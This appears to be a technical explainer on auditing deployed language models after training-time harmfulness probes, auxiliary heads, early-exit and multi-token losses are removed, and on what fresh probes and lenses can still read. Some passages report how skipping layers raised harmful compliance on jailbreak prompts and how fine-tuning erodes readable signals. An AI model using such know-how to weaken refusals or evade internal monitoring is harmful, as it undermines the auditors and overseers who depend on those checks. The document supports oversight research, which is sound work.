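# Auditing deployed models after their training-time heads, probes and losses have been removed

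## Heads, probes and auxiliary losses, and what deleting them removes

An auxiliary component of a neural network is a part that the developer uses during training and leaves out of the deployed model. It may be an extra prediction head, a probe, a decoder that turns internal states into text, or an added term in the loss, the error score that training reduces. Engineers have used such components for years for reasons unrelated to oversight. The image classifier Inception v3, for example, has a side branch that predicts the label from partway through the network. The branch helps train the model, and the developer can discard it afterwards, as Alain and Bengio noted in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Some auxiliary components also let people read what a network has computed on the way to its answer. When the developer deletes one of these, anyone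 who examines the model later loses that means of inspection.

That later examiner is often a third party. In a third-party audit, an outside body checks a developer's safety claims, models and practices. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that these audits should rest on access to information the developer does not publish. The developer usually commissions the audit under a private contract. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they comply with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

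### A head at layer 16

A language model with 32 layers, for example, receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, every layer receives a vector of numbers, alters it and passes it on. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. After the last layer, an output head converts the final hidden state into a probability for each possible next token. The layers and the output head make up the backbone, which is the part the developer keeps and deploys.

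Now attach a small classifier to the hidden state at layer 16, at the last token of a user's request. It multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability p that the request is harmful:

p = σ(v·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, v is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If hidden states have 4,096 entries, the classifier consists of 4,097 numbers, while the backbone has billions.

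An auxiliary head is a small module that predicts something from a hidden state, and its error also trains the backbone. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher fits to read a property from hidden states, and its error trains only the probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the standard procedure as two separate steps. The developer first trains the original model on its own task. The researcher then uses that model only to produce hidden states, and trains the probe to predict labels from them.

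A researcher can also run a detached probe, one whose error never reaches the backbone, while the backbone is still training. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers. In their diagrams, they drew a diode, which lets current through in only one direction, on the line from the network to the probe to show that the probe receives the hidden state but sends no correction back.

Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, fitted a harmfulness probe very like the one above. They used a layer-skipping version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer open model from Meta, and trained a separate linear probe at every layer on the hidden state of the last input token. At layer 16, the probe reached an AUC of 0.946 on unseen prompts, meaning it scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 95% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a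 linear readout of ten categories of harm had an average AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.497 for the same procedure on shuffled labels.

AUC measures only how well a detector ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. A detector with an excellent AUC can still miss most harmful requests if its operator sets the alarm threshold too high. A good score on one collection of prompts also may not carry over to another.

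### The joint objective

With an auxiliary head attached, training looks for backbone weights θ and head weights φ that together minimise two errors:

min over θ, φ:  L_task(θ) + w·L_aux(g_φ(h_θ(x)), y)

L_task is the ordinary language-modelling error, which penalises poor next-token predictions. In the second term, x is a request, h_θ(x) is its hidden state at layer 16, g_φ is the head, and y is the correct label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. L_aux penalises the head for a wrong prediction, and w sets how much that penalty counts. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) uses an objective of this form for RECAP, a method of keeping chosen content readable. In the running example, φ consists of v and b.

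The second term depends on θ as well as φ, because the head's prediction depends on the hidden state, which depends on the backbone. Suppose a request is harmful (y = 1) and the head gives it p = 0.3. If L_aux is cross-entropy, its slope with respect to the hidden state is (p − y)·v = −0.7v, so a training step changes the backbone's weights to move this request's hidden state slightly further along v. For a harmless request (y = 0) with the same p, the slope is +0.3v and the hidden state moves the opposite way. Over many examples, the two kinds of request separate along v, and a linear classifier can easily tell them apart.

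Only layers 1 to 16 receive this correction. Layers 17 to 32 come after the point where the head attaches, so the gradient of L_aux with respect to their weights is zero. They are trained only by L_task, though they must adapt to the altered hidden states from the earlier layers.

If the developer detaches the classifier, the gradient of L_aux stops at the hidden state. L_aux then updates the classifier's parameters v and b but not the backbone's parameters θ, so training produces exactly the same backbone as it would have without the classifier.

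At release, the developer deletes the head or probe parameters φ and ships the backbone parameters θ. Deleting an auxiliary head does not undo the effect its loss had on the backbone during training, whereas a detached probe never affected the backbone. Some auxiliary losses, such as a penalty computed directly from the hidden states, have no φ, so there is nothing to delete from the model file, and only the training code shows that the loss existed.

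### Parts off the path and parts on it

The model does not use the harmfulness head to compute its output. Let H_θ(x) be the layer-16 hidden states at all positions, and let c_θ be everything the backbone does after them. The model's output is c_θ(H_θ(x)), which does not contain the head's parameters φ. Deleting φ therefore leaves the output probabilities unchanged for every input, so any behavioural test, whether of refusals, resistance to manipulation or mathematical skill, must give the same result before and after the deletion, apart from random sampling variation. A developer who reports that scores held steady after the head was removed has confirmed that the deletion was clean, but this is no evidence about what the head did during training. The useful comparison for that would be with a second model trained without the head, which developers seldom have a reason to build.

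Removing the head does change what users see if the surrounding software blocks requests whenever the head's score is high, even though the model doesn't use the head to compute its reply.

Removing an on-path part can change a model's output because later computation uses what that part produces, whereas removing an off-path part has no effect on output. The backbone's own layers are the clearest example of on-path parts. Li and Harris compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two adapted versions that skip some of its computation for efficiency. On WildJailbreak, a set of harmful test prompts, the full model gave harmful responses to 8.33% of prompts, and the adapted versions to 41.67% and 31.25%. Skipping even a single layer can change a refusal into compliance. When asked to write a fake news report about a government disaster, one layer-skipping model refused when layer 21 ran and complied when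 Li and Harris made it skip that layer. Skipping one later layer turned a refusal into harmful compliance for six pairs of prompt and layer, but 170 other refusals didn't change. A small test could therefore miss the effect of removing an on-path part.

Some developers deliberately build a readable part into the path from input to prediction. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, for example, describes concept bottleneck models, which make predictions through a layer of named concepts. The developer cannot remove that layer and still have the same model.

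Deleting the harmfulness head removes a way to read the model's hidden state. Before deletion, an engineer could run any request as far as layer 16 and get p. After deletion, the backbone computes the same hidden state, but v and b are no longer there to convert it into a probability. Someone who has the weights and a supply of labelled requests can fit a fresh probe, meaning one fitted from scratch on the model under audit, but someone who can only send prompts and read replies cannot. A developer may have kept a copy of v and b, but if the backbone was trained further afterwards, they may no longer match its representation.

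### Decodable, used, and trained in

An auditor could ask whether information about harmfulness can be decoded from this model, whether the model uses that information, or how the developer trained the model. These questions need different evidence, and published work has often treated proof that information can be decoded as proof that the model uses it.

Content is decodable when a newly trained probe can read it from a hidden state. The evidence is the probe's score on held-out examples, together with controls that rule out memorisation and superficial cues. *False Sense of Security* (2025) shows why the controls matter. Its harmfulness probes scored above 98% on familiar data but below 35% on two unfamiliar sets of harmful prompts. Dingeto takes every decodability figure from independent probes rather than from the heads trained with the model, since a head and a backbone trained together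 may have adapted to each other.

A model uses content if altering that content internally changes the model's output. Evidence of use has to come from this kind of intervention, because a probe's score cannot establish it. Belinkov points out that the probe is trained after the original model is finished, and that the original model's task plays no part in the score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, accordingly treats decodability as a correlational and fairly coarse finding.

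In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) showed that removing a property that a probe can detect does not always hurt a model's predictions. They worked with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. To remove a property from its hidden states, they fitted a linear classifier for the property, erased the directions it used, and repeated this until no new classifier did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered hidden states to BERT's word-prediction layer. Removing fine-grained parts of speech cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Erasing the same number of random directions cut it only to 56.5%, so much of the damage came from losing the grammatical content. A probe could find the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but removing this information left word-prediction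 accuracy at 94.2%, compared with 94.0% before.

Those figures concern BERT's last layer with all the words visible. When Elazar and colleagues hid the target words, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase beginnings lowered performance by about 0.8 points, compared with about 0.25 for removing random directions. Whether a model uses some information therefore depends on the layer and the task, and a null result at one layer doesn't rule out that the model used it at an earlier one. Bau Lab's tutorial also describes cases of the opposite error, where an intervention changes the output but a linear probe finds nothing because the model holds the information in a form that no weighted sum picks out.

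For harmfulness, the evidence is mixed on whether a readable signal affects the model's answer. Of 200 harmful prompts that Li and Harris examined, 62 already read as harmful at layer 20 and still got a harmful answer, so the signal does not determine what the model will do. It may still have some influence. Li and Harris also took a request for a tutorial on repairing login vulnerabilities and replaced its last-token hidden state at layer 16 with the one from a request about exploiting them. The reply then opened with a partial refusal before explaining repairs, while a random vector of the same size had no such effect. This suggests that something at layer 16 affects refusal. It does not show that the probe's direction v is responsible, because the test used only one pair of prompts and replaced the whole hidden state, not just the part a harmfulness probe reads.

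A good probe score is weak evidence about how the developer trained the model, because content can be decodable even if no one trained a head to make it so. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits and found that its random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. In ResNet-50, an image classifier trained without probes, the labels became steadily easier to decode with depth, and the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. So if a fresh probe finds harmfulness at layer 16 of a released model, the developer may have trained the model with an auxiliary head that was later deleted, with a detached probe, or with neither.

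An auditor can distinguish these cases using records: the training code with its loss terms, the value of w, the layer, the labelled data, and checkpoints from before and after the term was added. Brundage and colleagues include training processes and staff interviews, along with model internals, in the access they think auditors should have. A saved copy of the head helps less, because an auxiliary head and a detached probe both consist of a v and a b, and those 4,097 numbers do not show whether errors ever reached the backbone.

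## Deep supervision and early-exit heads

The harmfulness head at layer 16 needs labels from outside the model's ordinary training data, because someone has to mark each request as harmful or harmless. A developer can avoid this labelling by training a middle layer to predict what the whole network is already learning to predict, such as the class of an image or the next token of a text. Engineers call this deep supervision and use it to make networks train better or answer faster. Any help it gives to someone inspecting the model is a by-product, and whether that help remains after release depends largely on whether the middle layers had their own heads or used the model's final one.

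### How a side head's gradient travels

Each layer of a modern language model adds an update to the hidden state it receives:

h_l = h_(l−1) + f_l(h_(l−1); θ_l)

Here θ_l stands for the weights of layer l. A head at layer k multiplies h_k by a matrix W_k, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and then applies softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities p_k that sum to 1. If the head's error L_k is cross-entropy, its slope with respect to the hidden state is

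∂L_k/∂h_k = W_kᵀ(p_k − y)

where y has a 1 at the correct token and 0 everywhere else. This is the (p − y)·v of the harmfulness head, with one direction for each token in place of the single v. The chain rule then carries the slope down through the layers in between:

∂L_k/∂θ_l = (∂h_l/∂θ_l)ᵀ (I + J_(l+1))ᵀ … (I + J_k)ᵀ W_kᵀ(p_k − y)  for l ≤ k

∂L_k/∂θ_l = 0  for l > k

I is the identity matrix, and J_j contains the partial derivatives of f_j with respect to its input. The second line explains why layers 17 to 32 received no gradient from the harmfulness head's loss.

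Suppose a developer puts heads at layers 8, 16 and 24 of a 32-layer model and keeps the ordinary loss at the end. Layer 5 receives the sum of four gradients, layer 20 receives the sum of two, and layer 30 receives only the gradient from the ordinary loss. The extra losses therefore affect the early layers most.

The rule has an exception when the side head W_k is also the model's final output head. L_k then has a gradient with respect to that head, so the side loss changes how the deployed model turns its last hidden state into words, even though layers k+1 to 32 receive no gradient from it.

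### Side classifiers in image networks

Early deep networks lacked the "h_(l−1) +" in the layer formula, so the product above contained only the J matrices. If each matrix halves the gradient, 20 layers shrink it about a millionfold, and the lowest layers barely learn. A head partway up gives those layers a gradient that has passed through fewer layers.

*Deeply-Supervised Nets* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2014) added such supervision at every hidden layer. According to *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015), each hidden layer feeds its own support vector machine, a standard classifier, and training minimises the sum of the final loss and these companion losses. Lee and colleagues wanted hidden layers to learn in a way that was "direct and transparent" as well as accurate. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), they listed interpretable features among the open problems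 of 2013, along with vanishing gradients and slow convergence.

The best-known case is GoogLeNet, the 22-layer network with which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, won that year's ImageNet image-classification contest. They attached two auxiliary heads, after layers 9 and 15, and trained the network on

L = L_final + 0.3·L_9 + 0.3·L_15

Both heads were discarded at inference. They were much bigger than a linear probe. Each had a pooling step, a convolution with 128 filters, a layer of 1,024 units and an output for 1,000 classes. Those dimensions give the two heads a total of about 6.4 million weights, nearly as many as the roughly 6.8 million in the network that remained.

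The heads helped less than their designers had hoped. *Interflow* (2021) puts GoogLeNet's gain from them at about 0.5% in ImageNet accuracy, and notes that one head did almost as well as two. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) compared training runs with and without the heads and found the curves virtually identical until both networks neared high accuracy, when the network with heads edged ahead. Removing the lower head did no harm. The paper concludes that the heads act as a regulariser, which keeps a network from fitting accidents of its training data, and that they do little to speed up early learning. *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020) reports that simple classifiers on the hidden layers may even lower performance in very deep networks.

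An auditor cannot use an effect this small to tell from a released network's accuracy whether it once had side heads, because ordinary differences in data and tuning can easily change accuracy by half a point.

### Multi-token prediction

The large-scale version in today's language models looks further along the text. Ordinary training asks the model, at position t, for token t+1. Multi-token prediction adds K heads that ask for the tokens after that one. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, writes the objective as

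L = L_next + λ·(1/K)·Σ L^(k), summed over k = 1 to K

where L^(k) is the cross-entropy for the token k+1 places ahead and λ sets how much the extra predictions count. These heads sit on top of the layers that produce the ordinary prediction, not halfway up. Their gradient therefore reaches every one of those layers.

There are two common designs for predicting several future tokens. Researchers at Meta introduced the parallel design, in which every head reads the backbone's last hidden state directly. DeepSeek-V3 introduced a sequential design, in which each extra module builds on the one before it, and many frontier models have since copied it. Teoh lists DeepSeek's V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained to predict several future tokens. In either design, each module usually computes a new hidden state, which the backbone's output head converts into token probabilities.

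After training, the modules can also speed up generation through speculative decoding. They draft several tokens using little compute, the full model checks the drafts in one pass, and the system keeps those consistent with the full model's predictions. NVIDIA gave Nemotron 3 Ultra an additional training phase just to bring the modules' predictions closer to the model's own, and some developers use the modules to generate text faster during reinforcement learning. An operator who wants this speed has to keep the modules, but the backbone can predict the next token without them, so a developer who doesn't need the speed can drop them. An auditor can therefore tell whether a particular download includes the modules from the list of weight matrices in the file, but not from knowing that the model was trained with them.

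Some developers may drop the heads before training ends. Aynetdinov and Akbik (2025), in *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models*, tested a "reverse curriculum" that starts with all the heads and removes one at regular intervals until only the main head is left. They judged every model on its main head alone, the only one left in a deployed model whose extra heads have been removed. They measured prediction error in bits per byte, where lower is better. Among models of 1.3 billion parameters that read ordinary subword tokens, the one trained only on the next token scored 1.08 and one with four heads throughout scored 1.19. The reverse curriculum scored about 1.12 but lost the faster decoding that extra heads allow. Among models that read raw bytes, the reverse curriculum did better than next-token training, scoring about 1.12 against 1.14. Training with heads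 that are later removed can therefore leave the backbone either worse or better at its main task. These were small models trained on little data, about 1.7 billion subword tokens, and Aynetdinov and Akbik cite earlier work in which the benefit grew with model size.

Details that leave no mark on the file also affect the backbone. Teoh shows that the gradient from each extra head splits exactly into two parts:

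Wᵀ(p − x) = Wᵀ(p − q) + Wᵀ(q − x)

Here p is the head's early prediction of a token, x is the actual token, and q is the model's prediction of that token once it has read all the preceding ones. The first part pulls the head towards the model's later, better-informed prediction. The second part is mostly noise, and Teoh's method, Soft-MTP, keeps it out of the heads and the backbone with a one-line code change. In models from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters, this lowered next-token error compared with standard multi-token training. The change adds no parameters, so two developers could release files of the same shape whose backbones had received different gradients, and an auditor would need the training code to tell which was which.

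An auditor could try to rebuild heads of this kind. In *On Multi-Token Prediction for Efficient LLM Inference*, Mehra, Alonso Garcia and Mauch (2025) fitted them to frozen models that had learned only to predict the next token. With the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model family, the correct second token was among the new head's top five guesses 60.7% of the time on German-to-English translation. The figure rose to 77.7% with a slower method, in which they fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way, ran it on each likely next token and averaged the predictions that followed. Training the backbone together with the heads closed only part of the gap, reaching 66.7% at best. They suggest that the middle layers specialise early in predicting the next token and discard information a head would need to predict later tokens.

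That is discouraging for a backbone that never had such heads. A backbone trained with them may be easier to work with, since the deleted heads' losses pushed it to keep information about later tokens, but this experiment did not test that case.

### Early exit

An early-exit model uses its side head at run time. It stops at a middle layer and outputs that head's prediction, which saves the computation of the remaining layers.

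Most early designs gave each exit its own output head. In a language model this adds many parameters, because each head needs a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. In Aynetdinov and Akbik's 1.3-billion-parameter model, one additional linear head has 65 million parameters, so twenty would have as many as the model itself. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) instead sends every layer's hidden state through the model's existing output head, so there is no separate head to delete. The auxiliary component consists only of loss terms and a training procedure that randomly skips layers, skipping later ones more often so that the model relies on them less.

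The loss terms are not equal. Before normalisation, the weight on the exit after layer n, in a model with N layers, is

e(n) = s·(1 + 2 + … + (n−1))  for n < N

e(N) = (N−1) + s·(1 + 2 + … + (N−2)) 

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer picks. For Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, Elhoushi and colleagues set s to 0.2, which gives the exit after layer 16 a weight of 24 and the final layer a weight of 124. They also found that supervising every exit at every step slowed training and hurt the last layer, so they rotated the exits, and each one counted only once in eight steps.

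They continued training Llama 2 7B in this way on 52 billion tokens. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model's prediction is split between, so lower is better. On Wikipedia text, reading layer 16 through the output head gave a perplexity of 1,900 before this training and 8.12 after it, while the last layer's perplexity barely changed, from 4.32 to 4.30. Layer 16 was still much less accurate than the last layer, answering about 4% of the questions in one open-ended test correctly, against 23%. The training could also make the last layer worse. In the newer Llama 3 8B, that layer's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 66.5% to 60.5%.

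A system with early exits also needs a rule for when to stop. A common choice is to stop when the middle layer's prediction looks confident, and Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimLens*, measure confidence by entropy:

E_l = −Σ p_l(v)·log p_l(v), summed over all tokens v

If a layer puts 95% on one token and 5% on another, the entropy is about 0.20. With a 60–40 split it is about 0.67. With a threshold of 0.3, the model would stop at that layer in the first case and continue in the second. A low-entropy prediction is concentrated, but it can still be wrong. In this system a small trained linear map supplies the probabilities, and the operator has to keep it because deleting it would change where the model stops and possibly what it answers.

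LayerSkip always exits at the same layer instead of using a confidence rule. It drafts several tokens from that layer, then runs the remaining layers to check them all at once. It keeps the drafted tokens before the first disagreement and replaces the first wrong token with the full model's. This made generation up to 2.16 times as fast.

### Which reader is left after release

An exit in LayerSkip applies the model's final normalisation, a rescaling step, and then its output head to a middle hidden state. Researchers have long done the same to ordinary models as a way of inspecting them, under the name logit lens. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, write it as

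LogitLens(h_l) = W_U·Norm(h_l)

where W_U is the output head's matrix. So if a developer trained exits through the shared output head, the reader ships with the model. Anyone who holds the weights can apply it at layer 16 and see which tokens that layer favours, with no labels and no fitting.

If each exit had its own head, the developer can delete those heads, leaving the auditor with only the final output matrix, which the middle layers were never trained to match. The hidden state may still contain the prediction, but in directions that only the missing W_k was trained to read. A head from another training run would not work as a substitute. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) compared two small language models that differed only in their random seed and found that their middle layers held concepts in directions about as unrelated as random ones, although their output heads matched well.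 Multi-token modules are an intermediate case, because the output head they used remains but the layers that prepared a hidden state for it do not.

The logit lens also works on models with no exit training, but badly in the middle layers, as the perplexity of 1,900 shows. The usual repair is the tuned lens, which fits a small correction for each layer:

TunedLens(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l·h_l + b_l)

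An auditor can fit the tuned lens's matrix A_l and vector b_l from the released weights and ordinary text, choosing them to bring the layer's prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. The fitted lens differs from a deleted exit head because the head learned to predict the true next token, while the lens learns to predict the model's own output. The lens is therefore not trained to reproduce cases where the old head disagreed with the final answer, which may be the cases an auditor cares about.

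A tuned lens can also fail to transfer to new data. Ma and colleagues trained one for LLaMA-7B on ARC, a set of school science questions, where its best layer answered 70.6% correctly. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, its best layer answered 52.6% correctly. Their own method decodes a middle layer using the model's upper layers. It keeps only the hidden states of the first token and the last prompt token, and passes them through the remaining layers. This reached 84.9% on BoolQ from layer 16, with no training and only the deployed weights. Because the upper layers are still computing, a correct answer shows that the middle state contains enough information to reach the answer, but not that the model had already reached it by layer 16.

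The logit lens may also provide evidence of how a developer trained a model. After exit training, middle-layer perplexity on Wikipedia fell from 507 to 10.5 for Llama 2 13B and from about 110,000 to 12.2 for Llama 3 8B. An auditor who found a value near 10 in an unfamiliar model of this type would have some reason to ask whether the developer used exit losses. A high value would be only weak evidence against exit losses, because a model trained with separate exit heads may still have high perplexity when the shared head is applied to its middle layers.

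### What readable layers can cost

Exit training makes hidden states easier to decode through the output head, but it may change what other information they hold. Oskin tested this in August 2026 on language models with 12 layers and 125 million parameters, each trained on about 8.9 billion tokens of web text.

In the ordinary versions, most of the middle layers' work lay nearly at right angles to the directions the output head reads. Oskin argues that this is useful because attention mixes information from different positions in a text, and if that information already carried next-token predictions, mixing would blur them together. To test the idea, Oskin took the vectors that attention mixes and rotated them 10° towards the output head. The rotation did 64 times as much damage as a random one of the same size. With the mixing switched off, the two rotations did about equal damage.

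Oskin then trained models with a penalty that pressed every layer towards the output head. At each layer it compared the logit-lens scores with the model's final scores, both treated as vectors, and penalised any angle between them. To count how many directions the hidden states were using, Oskin took the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²

The λ_i are the variances of the hidden states along their principal directions. If 14 directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 14. With variances of 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18 = 2, because one direction has most of the variance.

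| | Ordinary training | Every layer pressed towards the output head |
|---|---|---|
| Usable runs | 5 of 9 seeds | 6 of 15 seeds |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 19.2 | 19.5 |
| LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word | 0.266 | 0.258 |
| BLiMP, telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones | 0.805 | about 0.80 |
| Participation ratio, first seven measured layers | 24 | 14 (runs from 9 to 21) |

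All three quality scores stayed within the range of the ordinary runs, while the effective number of dimensions fell from 24 (which Oskin rounds to about 25) to 14. The models also reached their answers differently, which none of the three quality tests detected. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, raised the correct token's score enormously, and attention lowered it by almost as much.

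The result depends on the kind of pressure. Oskin also tried a penalty that made each layer match the final probabilities themselves, which is closer to what early-exit training does. Quality fell, with perplexity rising to 22.0 and LAMBADA dropping to 0.191 at the same strength. LayerSkip differs from both penalties because it gives the early layers small weights and usually starts from a finished model, so it may not shrink the middle layers by the same amount. Oskin also averaged only usable runs, excluding those whose hidden states had collapsed to a few directions. All the models were small and of one type, and Oskin leaves open whether the loss of dimensions would matter in larger ones.

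A lower participation ratio also doesn't show that a model has lost any particular content. The ratio weights directions by variance, and a low-variance direction can still carry information that a probe can read. In another of Oskin's experiments, two groups of models performed equally well with ratios of 30 and 54. To find out whether exit training had removed a model's readable harmfulness signal, an auditor would have to fit new probes to that model and to an otherwise identical one trained without exits.

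### An early match is not a cause

Suppose the logit lens shows "Paris" at layer 16 and the model goes on to answer "Paris". This shows that the answer was decided at layer 16 only if the system exits there, because the early prediction is then the output. Even in LayerSkip's draft-and-check mode, the full model determines every final token, so the early prediction affects the speed of generation but not the text.

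The layer formula shows why. Leaving out the final normalisation, a token's final score is the sum of what the layer-16 state contributes and what each later layer adds:

w·h_32 = w·h_16 + w·f_17 + … + w·f_32

Here w is the output head's row for that token. Suppose "Paris" leads "London" by 1 point at layer 16 and the later layers add 8 more. Erasing the early lead could flip the answer if the later layers added those 8 points because of it, but not if they would have added them anyway. The logit lens gives the same reading in both cases. In Oskin's ordinary models, the last few feed-forward layers supplied almost all of the answer's final score, and the last one alone supplied about a third.

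Deep supervision makes agreement between two layers' predictions even weaker evidence that one depends on the other. When a developer trains layers 16 and 32 to predict the same correct tokens, their predictions will tend to agree whether or not that dependence exists. A tuned lens has a similar problem because it is fitted to agree with the final output.

Early predictions also often change in later layers. Using the tuned lens on Pythia-6.9B, Gupta and colleagues found that the first layer's predictions were mostly very common words, and that later layers overturned about 80% of them. In an example from Elhoushi and colleagues, the word "range" led from layer 7 in Llama 1 7B, lost the lead between layers 22 and 26, and then returned as the final answer. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested models on chains of family relations. On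 the longest chains, the middle layers of Phi-4-Reasoning gave the right answer up to 50% of the time, but its final output did so only 10% of the time and often began with a blank line. The researchers suspect this is partly because the prompts lacked the format used in the model's training.

Finding out what the later layers depend on requires an intervention. Gupta and colleagues took a hidden state from Pythia-6.9B while it was judging whether a review was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. The later state therefore affects the answer. But like Li and Harris's swap at layer 16, this test replaced the whole hidden state, so it does not show that the early prediction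 was the cause. A more specific test would change only the part of the layer-16 state that favours "Paris" over "London", and compare the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction.

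## Heads trained to keep chosen content readable

An early-exit head only makes a middle layer better at predicting the next token. To keep other information readable at that layer, such as which words appeared recently in the text, a developer has to train a head on that information. Dingeto tested this in July 2026 with RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors). RECAP attaches linear heads to one layer and trains them to predict content the developer has chosen. It uses the joint objective described earlier, the next-token loss plus w times the heads' loss.

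The target has to come from outside the model, so that the heads' loss rises if the content disappears. Dingeto also tried an objective with no external target, which pulled each hidden state towards an imperfect reconstruction of itself. At every strength tested, this erased details that the reconstruction left out, including content that fresh probes had been able to read, while perplexity stayed the same.

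### Stories with known contents

Dingeto first used artificial stories whose contents a program could list exactly. Each story filled five slots in a fixed template: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto trained small transformers, with 8 layers and hidden states of 256 numbers, on 120,000 of these stories. The heads and probes read layer 4 between the third and fourth slots. At that point, an ordinarily trained model still held the name, which it would need again, but had partly lost the place and object.

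With RECAP, fresh probes read the designated slots with 100% accuracy in all five runs, two of which used a second template about a marketplace. The heads learned nothing about the activity or the ending, which the model had not yet seen, so they were not just exploiting regularities in the template. When Dingeto designated only some of the slots, the decodability of the others fell as a side effect, from 0.21–0.27 to 0.10–0.15, but this did not happen in a larger model.

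Dingeto also trained a separate model to describe the hidden state in words, and used fresh probes to check its claims. Of 1,200 claims about the first three slots of the ordinary model, 733 were false. The probes contradicted only 27 of the false claims with more than 90% confidence, because most of the content was too faint to read reliably. On the RECAP model, the probes were confident about every claim, and none was false.

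These gains came with a 0.001-nat increase in average loss, which raises perplexity by 0.1%. A nat is the unit of loss calculated with natural logarithms. A model that gives the correct token probability p has a loss of −ln p on that token, which is 1 nat when p = 0.37. Adding x nats to the average loss multiplies perplexity by e^x.

### A pretrained model

The larger model, Pythia-160M, has 160 million parameters. Dingeto continued its training on 500 million tokens, with heads on layer 6, where each hidden state has 768 numbers. The heads had to recover which words from a list of common content words had occurred in the last 64 tokens, and which one stood eight tokens back. A script can work out both answers from the text, so nobody has to label the data by hand.

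The table gives the results for the first fact. A balanced loss gives extra weight to the cases in which a word is present.

| Designated words | Heads' loss | Fresh-probe AUC | Added next-token loss (nats) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | none | 0.77–0.80 | – | – |
| 8 | unbalanced, w = 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.047 | 4.8% |
| 64 | unbalanced, w = 1.0 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.064 | 6.6% |
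| 64 | balanced, w = 0.1 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.010 | 1.0% |
| 512 | balanced, w = 1.0 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.14–0.20 | 15–22% |

The control already held a fair amount of this information, so the heads turned a moderately good signal into a nearly perfect one. The 0.010-nat increase in loss is an average over three pairs of runs, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to 0.034, so the true increase may be zero. The increase for 512 words is clearly above zero. A linear head needs a direction in the hidden state for each word, and 512 words is a lot to fit into 768 numbers that the model also uses for its other computations.

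In all eight runs with heads, words that Dingeto had not designated were no easier to read than in the control, so the heads do not help an auditor who asks about something the developer did not anticipate.

### A low loss with nothing to read

With 512 words and an unbalanced loss, the heads reached a low loss, but training had not made anything decodable by a fresh probe. Many of the words were rare, and the heads had learned to predict "absent" every time.

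A head can reach a low loss on a rare word without using the hidden state. If a word occurs in 1% of the 64-token windows, a head that always gives it a probability of 0.01 has an average loss of 0.056 nats, compared with 0.69 for a head that always gives 0.5. Because such a head ignores the hidden state, its weights v are zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state, (p − y)·v, is then also zero, so the loss does not train the backbone to store the word.

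The balanced loss multiplies the weight of each window that contains a word by the inverse of the word's frequency, up to a limit of 100. If a word appears in 1% of windows, those windows then count about as much as the 99% without it. The best constant prediction becomes roughly 0.5, which gives a high loss, so the heads can lower their loss only by using the hidden state. With this change, Dingeto got AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 across all 512 words.

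A developer could give an auditor the training log of a head like the first one, but its falling loss and 99% accuracy would not show that the hidden state ever held the content. The head's AUC would expose this particular shortcut, since a constant score cannot rank examples, but it would not reveal whether a head and backbone had adapted to each other. Better evidence is a fresh probe's AUC on held-out text, compared with the AUC of the same kind of probe on a model trained without heads.

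### Fine-tuning without the heads

Developers usually train a model further after pretraining, and may drop the heads first. Dingeto tested this by removing the heads from the RECAP model with 64 designated words, then fine-tuning that model and the control on the next-token loss alone for 2,000 steps, or 131 million tokens of web text. Dingeto fitted new probes at every checkpoint, so the results do not reflect the separate problem of saved probes going out of date.

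| Fine-tuning step | Word presence, RECAP model (AUC) | Word presence, control (AUC) | Word eight tokens back, RECAP model | Word eight tokens back, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 and 0.99 | 0.77 and 0.80 | 99% | 12% |
| 250 | 0.83 and 0.85 | 0.77 and 0.80 | 32% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.81 and 0.82 | 0.77 and 0.80 | 18% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.79 and 0.81 | 0.77 and 0.79 | 17% | 14% |
| 2,000, with the heads' loss at every tenth step | 0.85 and 0.90 | – | 89% | – |

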